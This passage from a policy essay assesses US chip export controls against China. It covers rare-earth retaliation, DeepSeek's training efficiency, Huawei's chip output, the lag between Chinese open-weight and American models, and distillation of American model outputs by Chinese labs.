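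Only part of this retaliation was a response to the chip controls. The April measures came two days after Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs (Ratner and Danby, *The Fault Lines in China's Power*, 2026). Camba (2025), in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, described the measures as a response to both the tariffs and the semiconductor controls. The December 2024 ban is the clearest case of retaliation over chips alone.

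China's pressure worked. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that China's controls threatened to shut down the American car industry, and that China got the United States to roll back tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions. By August the Trump administration had also lifted its bans on selling China the H20 chip and American chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that October, the United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries and China paused its newest restrictions. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), Drezner's co-editors Farrell and Newman described how rare earths had helped China win concessions on chips.

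The software and the subsidiaries rule are better evidence of this than the chips are. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributed the later H200 decision to fear of disrupted trade, but added that China didn't want the chips, which makes it odd to count the decision as a concession China extracted.

Farrell observed in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, that China was closely copying American practice, including the foreign direct product rule. Camba stressed that Beijing used regulation rather than an embargo, which lets it influence how foreign companies adapt. According to NKK (2025), Sweden's national centre on China, China's licensing delays forced some European firms to halt production, and the delays may have been a deliberate warning to the EU against coordinating with Washington.

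Drezner's 2021 prediction that great powers would gain little by coercing each other was wrong in this case. The table in *The Sanctions Paradox* fits these events better, since it allows for moderate concessions by a rival when sanctions hurt the rival far more than the sender. China's demands were also narrow enough for Washington to meet by withdrawing a rule. Drezner was right that the United States was unready to defend itself. In 2021 he had urged it to declare which of its sanctions were meant for containment, so that nobody would expect concessions in return. The administration did roughly the opposite when it traded chip restrictions for minerals.

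The events of 2025 don't necessarily refute his judgment that the 2010 cutoff weakened China's leverage, because a weakened monopoly can still be strong. But they do suggest that many people were wrong to take reassurance from 2010 and conclude that a country uses up this kind of power by exercising it. The adjustment was slow and incomplete. New mines opened outside China, but prices fell once the alarm had passed, and the owner of the main American mine went bankrupt in 2015. Most of the refining stayed in China.

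The adjustment may go further this time. Dezenski and Swift (2025) argued that the rare earth market is small, that innovation is closing the gap and that allied countries are building other supply chains faster than many realize. Early in 2026 Vice President JD Vance gathered ministers from more than 50 countries to try to break China's hold on rare earths, according to Fishman, a former sanctions official. The meeting suggests that governments do not trust the market to adjust on its own.

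Fifteen years were not enough to replace Chinese refineries, so replacing ASML's machines could take a long time too. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) expects the chip controls to outlast China's rare-earth weapon. But the comparison is imperfect, because Western alternatives to Chinese rare earths failed when they stopped making money, while Beijing has shown that it will finance its chipmakers for strategic reasons. China is therefore likely to persist with chipmaking even when it is unprofitable.

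Drezner worries most about what happens if both sides succeed in making themselves independent. In his interdependence essay, he argued that trade restrains China. As evidence, he said it had sent Russia no weapons for the war in Ukraine because it valued its economic ties with the West more. Those ties are loosening, and China's share of American imports from Asia fell from nearly 70 percent in 2013 to 50 percent in 2022. Supporters of the controls may accept the risk of a less restrained China for a lead in compute, but the 2025 truce gives his argument some support, because each government backed down while the other could still hurt it.

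## DeepSeek and later Chinese models as a test of the controls

Drezner hypothesized in 2021 that disruptive innovation weakens a chokepoint and large fixed costs protect it. He thought a government with a fragile chokepoint should be more reluctant to use it, and that its targets would have more reason to look for a way around it than to make concessions.

AI depends on both kinds of industry. A factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars. Training methods are largely mathematics and code, so a small team can develop a better one in months, and anyone with enough chips can use it once the team publishes it. The hypothesis so implies that the chokepoint on chips should last a long time, while the American lead in AI models could shrink quickly. Drezner does not appear to have published a view on DeepSeek or later Chinese models, in his newsletter *Drezner's World* or elsewhere,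 so any verdict about them drawn from his framework is not his own.

### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, was about a year and a half old when it released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it had built on V3 and trained to reason at length before answering. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, Ball (2025) described R1 as the first model to publicly match OpenAI's reasoning model o1. DeepSeek published both models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could download and run the models.

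According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H800, like the A800, to China until October 2023. The H800 was a version of the H100 with the same processing power for AI work but an interconnect of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

A slow interconnect leaves chips idle while they wait for data from one another. The problem was acute for V3 because it is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small sub-networks, or experts, only a few of which process each word. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which saves a great deal of computation. But the experts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data.

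DeepSeek's engineers reduced this traffic by sending each word to experts on no more than four servers. They also set aside part of each chip for communication and scheduled the work so that one batch of data travelled while the chip processed another. Finally, they stored many of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which reduced both the calculation and the amount of data to move.

Training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek priced these at $2 each, which gives the $5.6 million that RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) and many others reported. The figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and test runs. In *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that it is also based on a rental price, though DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, which cost far more to assemble. At perhaps $30,000 a chip, the processors alone would have cost about $60 million.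 Mowshowitz objected most to people who quoted the V3 figure as the full cost of creating R1.

By 27 January DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT. That day the NASDAQ fell more than 3 percent and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025) noted that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, a record for any American company. Investors apparently feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a company that learns to train a model for less can also train a better one on the chips it already has.

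### Two readings of DeepSeek

John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* that the controls may be speeding up China's AI progress. On this view, labs that could not buy the best chips had to learn to do more with weaker ones. A December 2025 commentary in Fortune claimed that the controls had "barely slowed China down" and that Washington should abandon them.

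Others thought DeepSeek's success was a reason to tighten the controls. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, argued in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that DeepSeek had relied on chips it bought before Washington closed the loophole. RAND similarly called for smarter controls. FAI's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) called it shortsighted to treat the lab's efficiency as proof that controls are futile.

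Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, conceded that DeepSeek's engineering was good but thought scale would matter more. In a passage quoted in *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he wrote that the question was whether China could get millions of chips. If it could not, he expected the United States to lead alone, at least for a while. Amodei competes with DeepSeek, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

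The two readings are partly compatible, because a lab that is short of chips can learn to use them better and still have too few. They differ on the net effect, and V3 is poor evidence on that question. The H800's only serious handicap was its slow interconnect. V3 shows that good engineers could work around that, which is a much smaller feat than doing without advanced chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs could apply them to far more chips.

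V3 also wasn't quite the kind of disruption Drezner had in mind, because it didn't break the chokepoint by giving China another source of advanced chips. DeepSeek still used Nvidia's chips but needed fewer of them, which made the chokepoint less damaging.

Later models offer a better test, because Chinese labs trained them after the chips bought before October 2023 had begun to age. If a lack of compute holds Chinese labs back, they should fall further behind as American companies install newer chips. If scarcity makes them efficient enough to compensate, the gap should stay the same or shrink. A proper test would also require knowing how many smuggled and rented chips the labs used.

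The delay of DeepSeek's next model, R2, is some evidence for the compute reading. The National Interest's *Dynamic Precision* reported that US export rules and supply constraints had slowed work on the model. But Beijing's pressure on leading companies to use Huawei's Ascend chips added to the delay, so Chinese policy caused part of the shortage.

### Chinese chips in late 2026

China's chip industry has progressed much as the hypothesis would predict, with designs improving quickly and output growing slowly. At its conference in September 2026, Huawei said the training version of its Ascend 960 chip would arrive three quarters ahead of schedule. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted that the company also admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

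Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, were set to dominate China's AI server market by the middle of the year. That is weak evidence that they are catching up with Nvidia, because their market share rises whenever Nvidia's sales in China fall, regardless of how good their own chips are.

Total output is a more useful comparison. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes, and estimated that Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit its most important ways of expanding.

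Chinese companies also obtain Nvidia's chips, so they have more compute than Huawei's output suggests. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips, not far short of the "millions" in Amodei's question.

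Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first shipped them, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Some of these are ordinary servers that the controls don't cover. But the average price of servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia was between $350,000 and $450,000, which the researchers considered possible only if many contained AI chips.

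Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compared two policies that Washington might now adopt. The first would let Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. The second would strictly enforce the rules on smuggling and renting, and withdraw the H200 licences. The table gives the compute installed in the United States as a multiple of the total available to Chinese companies.

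| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production expands well | 2030, if it expands poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud providers | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every column, but by 2030 the size of that lead depends mostly on China's factories. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to self-reliance. If he were right and strict enforcement made Chinese production succeed, the lead in 2030 would be fivefold, no better than under the lenient policy with poor Chinese production. His argument is weaker for the next few years, because Chinese factories could not increase output fast enough to offset the loss of American chips.

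### How far Chinese models trail

Most leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so comparisons of open-weight and proprietary models are a fair guide to these labs' progress. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* (2026) lists eleven from DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to August 2026, ten of them Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. He took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached that score. R1 was 130 days behind at release. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

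On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro still led all open-weight models, with a score of 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The lag had grown to 93 days only because no stronger open-weight model had been released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about four months, both on a broad capabilities index and on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that China's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, matched the scores of proprietary models from six to seven months earlier. All these comparisons leave out models that American labs have built but not released.

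The models have also become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, but they judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune.

Chinese labs have therefore not fallen steadily further behind, although the simplest version of the compute reading predicts that they would. But a short lag is compatible with a large gap in compute. If "effective compute" (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods) grew tenfold a year in both countries, and American labs always had seven times as much, Chinese labs would reach each American level about ten months later, because that is how long a sevenfold increase takes at that rate. Doubling the American advantage to fourteen times would lengthen the lag by less than four months.

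These growth rates are only illustrative, but they show why stricter controls might greatly reduce China's compute but barely change its position on a benchmark. The controls would have more effect on how much work Chinese models can do. A country with equally good models and a seventh of the chips can run only about a seventh as many copies, and tests of a single model do not measure that difference.

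The value of a lead of a few months depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group described a dispute over whether fully automated self-improvement would give the first country to achieve it a decisive lead or take effect only gradually. If the lead would be decisive, even three months could matter enormously. If the effects would be gradual, China would get much the same benefits a little later, and the costs of the controls would be harder to justify.

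### Distillation

Chinese labs also learn directly from American models through distillation. A developer asks a strong "teacher" model questions and trains a smaller "student" on the answers. Only text has to cross the border, so chip controls cannot stop distillation. In January 2025, Michael Horowitz wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* that DeepSeek had built on existing open models and on outputs from closed ones such as OpenAI's, which suggested that the advantage of being first might be limited.

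Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The report, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), described a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples to train a model made by Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it repeatedly.

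An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competitors. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials replied that it was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against actual theft, but they promised nothing specific.

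An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but they don't show how much of the progress it explains, because many describe small projects with older American models and labs have little reason to publish how they trained their best models.

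If distillation explains most of the progress, the short lag is poor evidence that scarcity made Chinese labs inventive, and they will probably keep following American labs without overtaking them. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If engineering explains more, that supports Villasenor's reading and the prediction from Drezner's hypothesis that a lead in models is easy to erode. A Chinese lab reaching an important capability before any American lab would be strong evidence for engineering, because it could not have distilled that capability from an American model.

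Distillation also gives American labs a small version of the two powers that Farrell and Newman described, although neither they nor Drezner has applied the idea this way. OpenAI and Anthropic can examine customers' questions and close the accounts of those who appear to be collecting training data. Both powers are weaker here than in banking, because a few thousand questions can look like ordinary use and closing an account does not delete answers the developer has already saved.
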